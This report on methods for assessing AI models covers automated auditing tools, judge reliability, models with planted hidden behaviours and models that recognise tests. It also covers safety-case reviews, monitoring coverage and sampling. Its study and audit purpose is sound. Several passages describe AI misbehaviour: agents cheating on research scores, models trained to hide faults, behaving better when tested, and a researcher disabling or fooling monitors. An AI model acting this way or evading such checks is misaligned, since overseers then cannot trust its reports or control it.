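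Thresholds that cover few models at first can also come to cover many. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it, but warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. Schnurr has a similar worry about high-risk AI. Under a very low threshold, an ordinary employer could become a high-risk provider if its personnel staff used a general chatbot to summarise CVs. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from fewer triggers, but the concern seems fair.

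If too few changes trigger a new assessment, companies will go on using certificates for systems that have changed since the assessor tested them. The EU's transitional rules may encourage this. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already in use before the high-risk rules start to apply will come under the AI Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities have separate rules. The owner of an older system therefore has a reason to describe every update as minor, or to put off a large update that would make the system safer.

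An official can use small samples to check whether there are too few or too many triggers for re-assessment. They could pick 50 certificates and ask each company for its model's current fingerprint and a list of the tools the model can use. If many differ from what the assessor tested, and nobody has reviewed the changes, there are too few triggers. The official could also read the last 50 re-assessments. If almost none changed a conclusion while new systems waited months for a first assessment, there are probably too many triggers.

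## Automating tests with AI systems

If 1,000 changed systems a month each get a short check of 300 questions, and both the old and new versions answer them, there are 600,000 answers to mark each month. Only software can do that at a reasonable cost. Assessors have also begun to use AI models for harder jobs, such as inventing test scenarios, holding long conversations with the tested model and judging its behaviour. Anthropic argues that there are already far more behaviours worth testing than researchers can cover by hand.

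### How an automated test runs

Petri is an open-source testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that version 3.0 came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed development to the non-profit Meridian Labs. Petri runs on Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute that can test models from more than 20 providers and models on the assessor's own computer.

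A person starts a test by describing the behaviour of concern in a short text called a seed. One seed in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* specifies a user who is entering a manic episode without realising it, to test whether the model will support the user's destructive plans.

A second model, called the auditor in Petri, turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the tested model's standing instructions, plays the user, and invents the results of any tools the tested model tries to use, so no real code runs. In the example, the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty their savings that night and drive to Nevada.

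The tested model sees only this conversation. If it urges the user to talk to someone they trust, the auditor can rewind and try a softer approach, such as asking for help with a spontaneous road trip. Only the auditor keeps a record of the abandoned attempt, so it can check whether the tested model's caution depends on a few alarming words. A conversation lasts up to 30 turns by default.

A third model, the judge, then reads the whole record. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the judge can score 38 aspects of the conversation from 1 to 10 and give written reasons that cite particular messages. Some scores concern the test itself, such as whether the auditor carried out the scenario properly and whether the setup was plausible. Assessors should look at these first, because a low score for dangerous behaviour means little if the auditor never created the situation meant to elicit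 it.

Finally, people check a sample of the conversations. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains that the log keeps each conversation, its abandoned branches and the judge's scores. Reading only the worst-scoring conversations won't reveal misbehaviour that the judge missed, because it will be among the others. If someone reads 60 randomly chosen conversations that the judge called harmless and agrees every time, the judge could still be wrong about up to 5% of all the conversations it called harmless.

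Petri is good for exploring what a model might do. To measure how often it does one particular thing, an assessor can use Bloom, which has four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). A model studies the description of the behaviour, then writes many scenarios that might bring it out. Another model plays out the scenarios with the tested model, and a judge scores the results. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, runs on Petri's auditor and target software. Bloom can produce different scenarios each time, so anyone who publishes a result should include the full configuration.

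### Comparing a modified model with its base

Automated tests are especially useful for comparing two versions of a model, because a judge that is slightly too strict will be too strict with both. *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*, the documentation for the tool SimpleAudit, reports that differences between judges largely cancel out when assessors look at changes in scores. This is the project's finding about its own tool, but it makes sense.

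The assessor should compare the two versions' answers one question at a time. Suppose the furniture shop's assessor has 500 requests that the chatbot ought to refuse. The original chatbot complies with 20 of them and the fine-tuned version with 35, a rise from 4% to 7%. The paired results might look like this:

| | Fine-tuned version refuses | Fine-tuned version complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Original refuses** | 457 | 23 |
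| **Original complies** | 8 | 12 |

The two versions behaved alike on 469 requests. The fine-tuned version did worse on 23 of the other 31 and better on 8. If fine-tuning had no overall effect on safety, each of these 31 differences would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The fine-tuned version is probably less safe, and the true rise in unsafe responses is likely to be between about 0.8 and 5.2 percentage points. If the assessor had given each version a different set of 500 requests, that range would have been wider, from about 0.2 to 5.8, because one set might have been harder.

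The assessor can also estimate in advance how small a change the test will detect:

Smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(d/n)

In this formula, n is the number of questions and d is the share of them on which the two versions behave differently. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists. For the shop, d is 31/500, or 0.062.

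| Questions | Smallest difference the test will usually detect |
|---|---|
| 500 | 3.1 percentage points |
| 2,000 | 1.6 percentage points |
| 5,000 | 1.0 percentage point |

With only 100 questions, about six answers would change, and the assessor could not reasonably rule out luck unless all six got worse.

Models often give different answers to the same question, so the assessor should first run the original version twice to see how many answers change by chance. Long conversations vary even more, because the auditor adapts to what the tested model writes. When Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario five times, scores were fairly stable for scenarios that almost always or almost never brought out the behaviour, but varied a lot for those in between. Assessors should repeat these borderline scenarios.

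Testing for many behaviours at once also produces false alarms. If an assessor compares two versions of a model on all 38 of Petri's scores and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, about two scores will appear to change even if nothing has. It's better to choose a few important scores in advance and run a new test to check any unexpected change in the rest.

A comparison only shows whether the modified version is worse than the base model. If nobody has assessed the base model properly, the modified version could pass the comparison and still be dangerous.

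### How often judges agree with people

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and then had 11 judge models score them. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge ranks the conversations in the same order as the people did and around 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, at 0.86, followed by its Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With only 40 conversations, the true figure for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be between about 0.75 and 0.92.

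The people and Opus 4.1 agreed most often about very good and very bad conversations. This helps when an assessor only wants to count serious cases, but a person still needs to review borderline ones. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by correcting mistakes that these two Claude models made, so the models may do less well on a behaviour for which nobody has refined the instructions. Newer models are probably better judges, but an assessor should still repeat this kind of check for each new behaviour and judge.

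Some judges are also more consistent than others. When the researchers had each judge score the same conversation five times, the Claude models' scores rarely changed, while those from OpenAI's GPT-5 often did. Averaging several scores can reduce this noise, but it can't correct a mistake that a judge makes every time.

### Finding planted faults

Nobody knows exactly how often a real model misbehaves, so it's hard to tell how much a test misses. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and check whether the test finds it. In a 2025 trial of Bloom, Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to show ten odd behaviours, such as promoting themselves or forming emotional bonds with users. Bloom clearly separated the altered models from ordinary ones for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, because the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

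This was a fairly easy test, since Bloom already had a description of each behaviour. An assessor of a real model often doesn't know what to look for. *AuditBench* (2026) comes closer to this. It contains 56 models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviours and not to confess to them. The researchers then gave an investigator agent various tools and measured how well it found the hidden behaviours.

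Some tools that worked well in separate trials did little to help the agent. The most effective tools used other models to write a wide variety of prompts. Tools that examine a model's internal workings sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that need only the model's answers. This is encouraging for assessors without access to the weights.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the fault got into the model. Behaviours that a model had learned from artificially written documents were easier to find than those it had learned from demonstrations, and stronger training against confession made faults harder to find. Assessors usually don't know how a fault in a real model would have arisen, so they can't infer from the success rates in these experiments how likely a real audit is to find one.

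### When agents do the research

Assessors might also want agents to do more of the research, such as inventing a new kind of test or working out why a model misbehaves. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.8 on research tasks and got very different results.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which agents tried to fix ten known problems in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and weak resistance to jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them in training runs of about 30 minutes each. Separate software scored the results on several tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten problems, the model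 trained with the leading method also outperformed the original model on a test that the agents had never seen.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because their best method was the best of about 150 attempts, while the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers paid their human participants $150 an hour. A 48-hour run with five agents would cost about $960, plus the computing for training.

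In July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished research papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). It had six days and $3,000 of model credits for each. The papers' authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. The agent had completed all the engineering without help, but they rejected both of the agent's papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

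The agent started with sensible ideas, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of its credits unspent. It asked other AI systems to review its drafts, and they raised many of the problems the human authors later found, but it mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

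Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. A second attempt at one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers, and the results could well improve.

The most likely reason for the difference is that the August agents had a score to improve, while the July agent had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer. Much of an assessor's work requires that kind of judgment. An agent can run a hundred versions of a well-defined test overnight, but people still need to decide whether the test measures the right thing.

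### Judges and auditors that miss problems

A judge may miss faults that it shares with the tested model. If both tend to flatter users, for example, the judge may classify flattery as ordinary politeness. Models can also favour themselves. Gupta and colleagues found this tendency in Claude models when they had to choose between options, one of which was linked to the model itself.

An assessor can check for this problem by using judges from different developers. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used three, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If one judge rates models from its own family much more favorably than the other judges do, people should read the conversations on which they disagree. Comparing judges won't reveal a mistake they all make, so people should also read some of the conversations on which the judges agree.

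Chen and colleagues' check for cheating had this weakness because Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the suspected cases. They found that 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) involved cheating, but the true rate may be higher. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. Some agents also tried to disguise forbidden training data.

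The auditor may also not test a model hard enough. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing auditor models often refuse to play a malicious user or fail to draw out harmful behaviour, which makes the tested model look safer than it is. The choice of auditor can greatly affect the results. In one of Bloom's planted-fault tests, the altered and ordinary models differed by only about one point when GPT-5 was the auditor, compared with about six points with other auditors.

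Before trusting a clean result, an assessor should run the same test on a model known to misbehave. If that model also passes, the test is too weak.

### Models that recognise a test

Many capable models can tell when someone is testing them, and they may behave better as a result. Sometimes they mention the test in their reasoning, and these mentions are easy to count. To make the tests harder to recognize, Anthropic rewrote Petri's seeds with more realistic detail and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, the two changes reduced mentions of being tested by a median of 47.3% on Claude models.

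As a side effect, the changes made opportunities to misbehave harder to spot, and some models seem to have missed them altogether. A lower misbehaviour score could then be mistaken for better conduct when the model had only failed to detect the opportunity.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried to measure how recognisable tests are by showing a judge model one test conversation and one real one and asking which was the test. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would be wrong half the time. With ordinary Petri tests of whether a model cheats on coding tasks, it was wrong 4.6% of the time. When the auditor could use instructions, tools and code from actual products, the error rate rose to 32.8%.

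This helped much less when the scenario was unusual. In a test where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the judge was almost never fooled, even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate at which the judge was fooled to 15.0%, and then adding the materials raised it to 19.3%. The judge was also more likely to mistake real conversations for tests if they involved harmful requests. Even in a more realistic setting, a model may still be suspicious of any request dangerous enough to be worth testing.

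Making the coding tests more realistic didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. This is mildly reassuring, but the result covers only one model and one kind of misbehaviour, and most of the tests were still recognisable as tests. Anthropic has since released Dish, an add-on for Petri that tests a model with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use. Outside assessors can only benefit fully from Dish if the developer gives them those instructions and that software.

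### Scenarios that don't match real use

A convincing test may still cover the wrong situations, because the model that writes the scenarios may produce some kinds more often than others. When Gupta and colleagues asked several models to write political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while xAI's Grok 4 wrote more that leaned towards the Democrats. A test for political bias could therefore give different results depending on which model wrote the questions. Test sets that people write can also have errors and gaps, but a model can repeat the same gap across thousands of scenarios.

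Even with good scenarios, a 10% score doesn't mean the model will misbehave with 10% of real users. Anthropic says Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on how many scenarios give the model a chance to misbehave, and that choice is largely arbitrary. To estimate how often a problem will occur in practice, an assessor needs records of real use. For the furniture shop, the assessor could take a random sample of customer conversations and check how many resemble each test scenario.

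### Using a developer's models to assess that developer

Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs so that people would see its results as neutral. This was a sensible step, but an assessor still has to choose which models act as auditor and judge. Meridian's examples use Claude for both. Anyone who uses the same setup to test Claude depends on Anthropic for every model in the assessment. This could cause problems even if Anthropic doesn't cheat, because it could update the judge halfway through, or its models could all share a fault. Meridian also warns that providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests, and dangerous-capability tests can involve many of them.

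An assessor should use at least one judge from another developer. Running an open-weight judge on the assessor's own computer also prevents anyone else from changing it or cutting off access. But open models don't always make good judges. OSS 120b, one of the open models that Gupta and colleagues tried, seemed less suitable than most.

Developers can also train their models to do well on a public test. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8 by creating training data and selecting the data that gave the best Petri scores. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but because the data was selected to raise Petri scores, those scores are weaker evidence of better behaviour elsewhere. Outside assessors should write some of their own scenarios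 and keep them private.

### Which expert hours automation saves

Anthropic's Petri 2.0 study produced 362 conversations for each tested model. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 60 hours to read and score them all, but less than seven to check 40 of them. Automation also saves the time of playing the user in every conversation, and it makes a test easy to repeat when the model changes. It therefore suits the short check for modified models and continuous monitoring.

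Automation saves much less time on the decisions before and after the test. Gupta and colleagues ran four new tests on 16 models, and the tests took only a few days to devise and generate. But they describe the most hands-on part as checking early samples to see whether a test captures the intended behaviour. Anthropic says most of the work in writing seeds is thinking of possible behaviours and scenarios. People also have to check the judge, obtain realistic materials from the developer and decide whether a strange answer would matter in practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures wherever feasible, but want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming those the company has chosen.

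These remaining tasks mostly need experienced people, so automation won't reduce demand for them as much as it reduces total hours. It may even add to their work by finding more possible problems. If Petri flags 5% of 362 conversations as serious, someone has to investigate about 18 of them. At an hour each, that takes more than two working days per model, even if most are false alarms.

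## Assessing evidence, processes and use instead of every model

Even automated tests can require days of human work on each model. Assessors can save some of that time by checking evidence the developer has already gathered, auditing the procedure that all its models go through, or studying what happens once people use the models. These methods take less work because assessors trust something that a new test would have checked.

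### Checking the developer's argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, frontier developers typically argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to try to cause harm.

The furniture shop could write a small safety case for its chatbot. It might claim that the chatbot can't lose the shop much money, because the payment software limits automatic refunds to £20 and staff would notice if there were many small ones. A reviewer would split this into two claims, check the limit in the software, and ask who looks at the refund totals and how often. If staff look only once a month, the second claim is weak, even though everything the shop wrote is true.

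METR did the same on a larger scale in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. It considered eight ways this could happen, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and made four general claims about the model. For each claim, METR judged separately whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. Keeping these judgments separate helps because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

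METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but was uncertain about one of the four general claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR suspected that the model could recognise many of the tests as artificial.

The review also found a weakness in the evidence that a casual reader would have missed. Anthropic relied partly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought that Opus 4.6, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had first said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after a follow-up. The follow-up may have corrected a misunderstanding or put pressure on them.

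An assessor's questions can lead a developer to correct its evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic filled in an "assurance checklist" of statements that METR wanted to rely on. One was that no training had punished the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning, since such training might teach a model to hide them. Anthropic first answered that training pressure on the reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised its report.

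METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but completed only one interview before publishing. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the new model than into earlier ones. A reviewer can catch an honest mistake by asking good questions, but would have much more trouble catching a developer that gave consistent false answers.

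METR hasn't published the hours these reviews took. A small team worked on the Opus 4.6 review, and three weeks passed between Anthropic's first draft and the finished version. If three people spent half their time on it, that would be 180 hours, about as much as METR's shorter projects inside developers took. The developer's staff also have to spend time on a review, since METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points.

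### When the review needs evidence from elsewhere

METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from after release also mattered in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with this conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report.

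This seriously limits the use of such reviews in deciding whether to release a model. Before release, there is no record of public use to make up for a weak argument, so the reviewer has to run some new tests or say that the evidence is inadequate.

Reviews can also arrive late. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, but the document it reviewed described the situation on 15 July, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A warning that comes 16 weeks later can help improve the next report but can't affect what the company did in July.

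METR had much deeper access for this work than for its earlier reviews. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees. METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's report understated how much the company's AI development had sped up.

However, readers can't check most of the reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing the evidence could help other companies speed up too. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's data.

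A reviewer's list of objections can shrink without the model becoming any safer. METR's list for the 2025 pilot fell from 6 significant and 17 minor issues to 3 and 9 as Anthropic revised its report. Some of the revisions corrected real errors, but a developer can also improve its argument and remove an objection by wording a claim more carefully. A reviewer should therefore publish the first version of the review as well as the last, as METR did for Opus 4.6.

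### A worst-case test for an open-weight model

When OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, testing only the released version would not have covered the modified versions attackers might make, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). OpenAI therefore made its own modified version, fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Its internal safety group concluded that even this version did not reach "High", the company's threshold for serious danger.

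A result like this can cover thousands of future fine-tunes, as long as the people who make them have no better methods or data than OpenAI used. Few outside assessors could repeat the experiment, though. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI explains that the experiment required infrastructure and expertise uncommon outside major AI companies, so it asked METR and others to review its methods instead.

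METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. One led to further checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier version overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. Without the review, this mistake might have affected every conclusion that relied on the test.

But OpenAI restricted the review to changes it could make within 14 business days. It also said it had set thresholds for biological and chemical danger in advance, but didn't show them to METR. METR could therefore judge how rigorously OpenAI had tested the model, but not whether the thresholds were sensible. OpenAI also didn't ask METR to consider modification by someone with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the weights.

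### One audit for many models

Suppose a company releases 40 fine-tuned models a year and follows the same steps for each. Someone writes down the intended use, the team runs a fixed set of tests, and a manager from another department approves the release. An auditor who confirms that these steps are sensible and that staff follow them learns something about all 40 models and about next year's.

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct problems. To certify an organisation, auditors normally review its documents first, then interview staff and check samples of records to see whether it does what the documents describe. They return for smaller checks in each of the next two years and repeat the full audit before the certificate expires in the third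 year.

The auditors' time depends mainly on the size and complexity of the organisation, so doubling the number of models doesn't double the work. The auditors also don't need to know how to make a model misbehave, so they can come from outside the small group of frontier specialists. By about September 2025, seven certification bodies were close to accreditation for this work and 12 more were applying, according to UKAS, the British accreditation service.

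Even a careful auditor will miss some violations. If staff skipped the tests for four of the 40 models and the auditor checked eight chosen at random, the auditor would have about a 39% chance of missing all four. The auditor should therefore choose some of the models deliberately, such as those with the tightest release deadlines or the most powerful tools.

An auditor can also check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, as Illinois will require from 2028. The auditor lists the commitments in the framework, picks several releases, and asks for dated records that show whether staff kept each one. If the company promised to test for biological risks before release, the auditor can compare the test dates with the release date.

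Many commitments are too vague for an auditor to check. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies between 8% and 34%, partly because most used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. An auditor can hardly show that a company failed to consider something. The paper also found that some commitments had become weaker in later versions without a clear explanation, so the auditor should use the version in force when the company released the model. The auditor should also publish a list of the commitments that were too vague to check.

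### Why a good process can produce an unsafe model

If the company's standard test can't detect a particular danger, all 40 models can pass it despite posing that danger, and the records will be complete. A process audit makes this problem easier to overlook, because the auditor may take the completed test as evidence of safety without asking which dangers it can detect.

Anthropic surveyed its staff for its February 2026 risk report and recorded the results. An auditor who only checked whether Anthropic had done this would have confirmed that it had. But METR examined the survey itself and decided that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

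The process may also suit older models better than newer ones. A company that wrote its release procedure for chatbots may follow it faithfully for agents that can spend money, without testing how those agents spend it. An auditor should test a few models directly, including one with an ability that the company hadn't dealt with before. If the auditor finds a serious problem that the company's own tests missed, the other models that passed those tests need to be checked again.

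For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried a company-wide assessment of four developers that covered both their practices and their models. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission, and concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small operation of this kind but couldn't have made it very hard to stop.

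METR designed this assessment to run periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. METR considers this much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing a single model at release. That makes sense, since a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. But any of the companies could have left silently partway through. If the riskiest company leaves a voluntary assessment, the published results will make the industry look safer than it is.

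### Incidents and continuous monitoring

Once a model is in use, reports of real failures can show assessors what their tests missed. METR has collected incidents from developers' public reports, private disclosures and its own tests. It compares them by how far the agent went beyond its instructions and how much it tried to hide what it had done. A single well-documented real failure is enough to show that such a failure can happen, and nobody can object that the scenario was unrealistic.

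Incident reports are much less useful for estimating how often failures happen, because nobody reports an uneventful conversation and many failures go unnoticed. A company with a good reporting system may also look worse than one that never asks for reports. For this reason, METR recommended in its 2025 review that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that a claim that it found nothing concerning would be more convincing.

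Continuous monitoring, in which software flags suspicious model activity for a person to examine, can fill part of this gap. Its value depends heavily on how much activity it covers. In March 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's monitoring covered 10% of the activity in Claude Code, its coding tool, and recommended something closer to 100%. Monitoring a random 10% of sessions leaves a 90% chance of missing any one bad session, but only about a 12% chance of missing all of 20 bad sessions. It is therefore much better at finding repeated misbehaviour than a single disastrous act.

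A monitor can also fail on sessions it examines. A METR researcher playing a misbehaving model inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. Current models do their hardest thinking in written reasoning that a monitor can read, so avoiding detection would be much harder for them than it was for the researcher. This protection would weaken if future models could work out a complicated plan without writing it down.

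Monitoring also takes more staff time than it may seem. Suppose a service has a million sessions a day and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of them. At five minutes each, staff would spend about 83 hours a day on the 1,000 false alarms, which is full-time work for ten people. An outside assessor needs to read only a sample of the alerts, but should also plant some bad behaviour to see whether the monitor catches it, and find out what staff did about earlier alerts.

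None of this works for a model that someone has downloaded and runs privately.

### Paying people to report flaws

Software companies have long paid outsiders who find security flaws, and AI developers can likewise pay people who find ways around a model's safeguards. The company publishes rules on what people may test and how much it pays. Staff try to reproduce each submitted finding, and the company pays for the genuine ones and fixes the problems. Thousands of people may try approaches that a small team of assessors would not think of.

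The searching takes no work from assessors, but someone has to sort the results. If 500 people send reports and each report takes 20 minutes to check, that is about 167 hours of work, even if only a handful are useful. A company can reduce this work by asking for a standard form and a complete record of the conversation.

Genuine reports prove that flaws exist, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that there are none unless many capable people searched. Participants will also look for whatever pays best. If a company pays only for prompts that make the model give forbidden answers, participants have little reason to report that an agent deletes files by mistake.

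People who test in good faith also need to know that they won't lose their accounts or be sued for it. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for this kind of research if auditors follow established good practice. For open-weight models, a reward can still help people who choose a version later.

### Sampling a family of models

An assessor can learn about a family of modified models by testing a random sample. Suppose the assessor picks 300 of the 170,000 models based on Qwen, runs the same automated comparison on each, and finds that 12 are much less safe than their base model. The best estimate for the whole family is 4%, and the true share is probably between about 2.3% and 6.9%, or roughly 3,900 to 11,700 models. That range is narrow enough for a regulator to judge whether unsafe modification is common, and sampling takes less than 0.2% of the work of testing every model.

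The sample has to be random, unlike the hand-picked one that Han and Takahashi used. Sampling popular and unpopular models separately is also sensible. For example, the assessor could test all of the 100 most-downloaded versions and a random sample of the rest, and report a result for each group.

Sampling is much worse at ruling out rare dangers. If all n models in a random sample pass, the share of bad models could still be as high as about 3/n. For a sample of 300, this is 1%, or 1,700 of the 170,000 models in the Qwen family. Suppose only 17 models in the family could help someone make a weapon. A sample of 300 would have about a 3% chance of including at least one of them, and the assessor would need to test around 27,000 models to have a 95% chance.

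Harm can also be rare within a single model. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, a test with 500 conversations will miss it about 95% of the time. Yet it would happen about 100 times in a day with a million conversations. For rare and severe harms, an assessor will usually learn more from trying to cause the failure than from testing a larger sample. The assessor could search for models whose descriptions advertise weak safeguards, or fine-tune the base model, as OpenAI did.

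Even a perfect sample of public models leaves out the private ones. Someone who deliberately makes a dangerous version has little reason to upload it where an assessor can find it.

### Cryptographic proofs and hardware checks

Some future methods might let assessors rely less on a developer's statements without seeing its secrets. A developer could use a cryptographic proof to show that a test result came from a particular set of weights without revealing them. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so it isn't yet practical for the largest models. In a hardware check, a chip signs a record of the software it ran. Some AI chips can already do this, but an assessor would also need to know that the developer wasn't running something else on other chips.

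Audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 would need such tools most, and Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that neither level was feasible yet. Even if the tools work, they will only establish which model ran and what it produced, and people will still have to decide whether the test was the right one.

### Choosing a method

| Case | Start with | Add | What may still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
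| Frontier release | A review of the developer's evidence, with fresh tests where it is weak | A periodic assessment of the whole company | Evidence that the developer didn't collect or share |
| Small fine-tune of an assessed model | An audit of the modifier's process, including an automated comparison with the base model | Direct tests of a few of its models | Dangers that the standard test can't detect |
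| Open-weight family | Worst-case fine-tuning of the base model, with an outside review of the method | Sampling of public versions and rewards for reported flaws | Private versions and rare dangerous ones |
| High-stakes deployment | Direct tests of the complete system where people will use it | A process audit, continuous monitoring and incident reports | Rare failures and mistakes that nobody recognises |

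For small fine-tunes, the process audit only makes sense if the company modifying the models releases many of them. A company that fine-tunes one chatbot a year would do better to run only the comparison. A frontier developer can afford both, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is weak evidence about a new model's most dangerous abilities, so it shouldn't replace tests or specialist review.

High-stakes deployments need the most direct testing because evidence from use comes too late for the first people harmed. If a hospital uses an AI system to warn staff that a patient is getting worse, the first incident report may describe a death. The hospital could run the system alongside its existing procedure for a few months, without letting staff act on the warnings, and compare the two. This takes longer than reading the developer's safety case, but it would show how well the system works for the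 hospital's own patients before anyone depends on it.

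## Training assessors and certifying their competence

Reviewing a safety case, auditing a release procedure and testing a hospital's warning system take different skills, and few people have all of them. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who assess AI systems, write standards or train assessors. The interviewees agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, a grasp of law and policy, and experience of managing risk. They thought one person was unlikely to have deep expertise in all three, so they preferred teams of specialists to generalists.

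### Who belongs on the team

On an assessment team, machine-learning engineers build the software that lets a model attempt a task, and check whether failures come from the model or the software. Statisticians and experimental scientists decide how many attempts to run and what result would change the conclusion. Security testers look for ways past the safeguards and protect whatever the developer has lent the team. A subject expert, such as a biologist, can tell whether an answer that sounds right would work in a laboratory. Auditors know how to trace a claim back to a record and when to distrust that record. Lawyers turn legal requirements into something an engineer can test. Somebody also has to write a report that a company's board can follow and that doesn't claim more than the team found.

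The table shows two illustrative teams. One spends four months assessing a developer's newest frontier model. The other spends six weeks on an open-weight model that a bank has fine-tuned on old loan files to recommend whether to lend. The numbers are full-time posts, so ½ means half of one person's time.

| Role | Frontier model | Bank's modified model | Where such people work now |
|---|---|---|---|
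| Lead assessor | 1 | 1, who also writes the report | Assessment organisations and audit firms |
| Machine-learning engineer | 2 | ½ | AI companies and universities |
| Statistician or experimental scientist | 1 | ½ | Universities, drug companies and banks |
| Security tester | 1 | ¼ | Security firms |
| Subject expert | ½, in biology | ½, in credit risk | Laboratories; banks and their regulators |
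| Lawyer | ¼ | ¼ | Law firms and regulators |
| Report writer | ¼ | None | Research institutes and journalism |
| **Total** | **6 posts, about 4,200 hours** | **3 posts, 720 hours** | |

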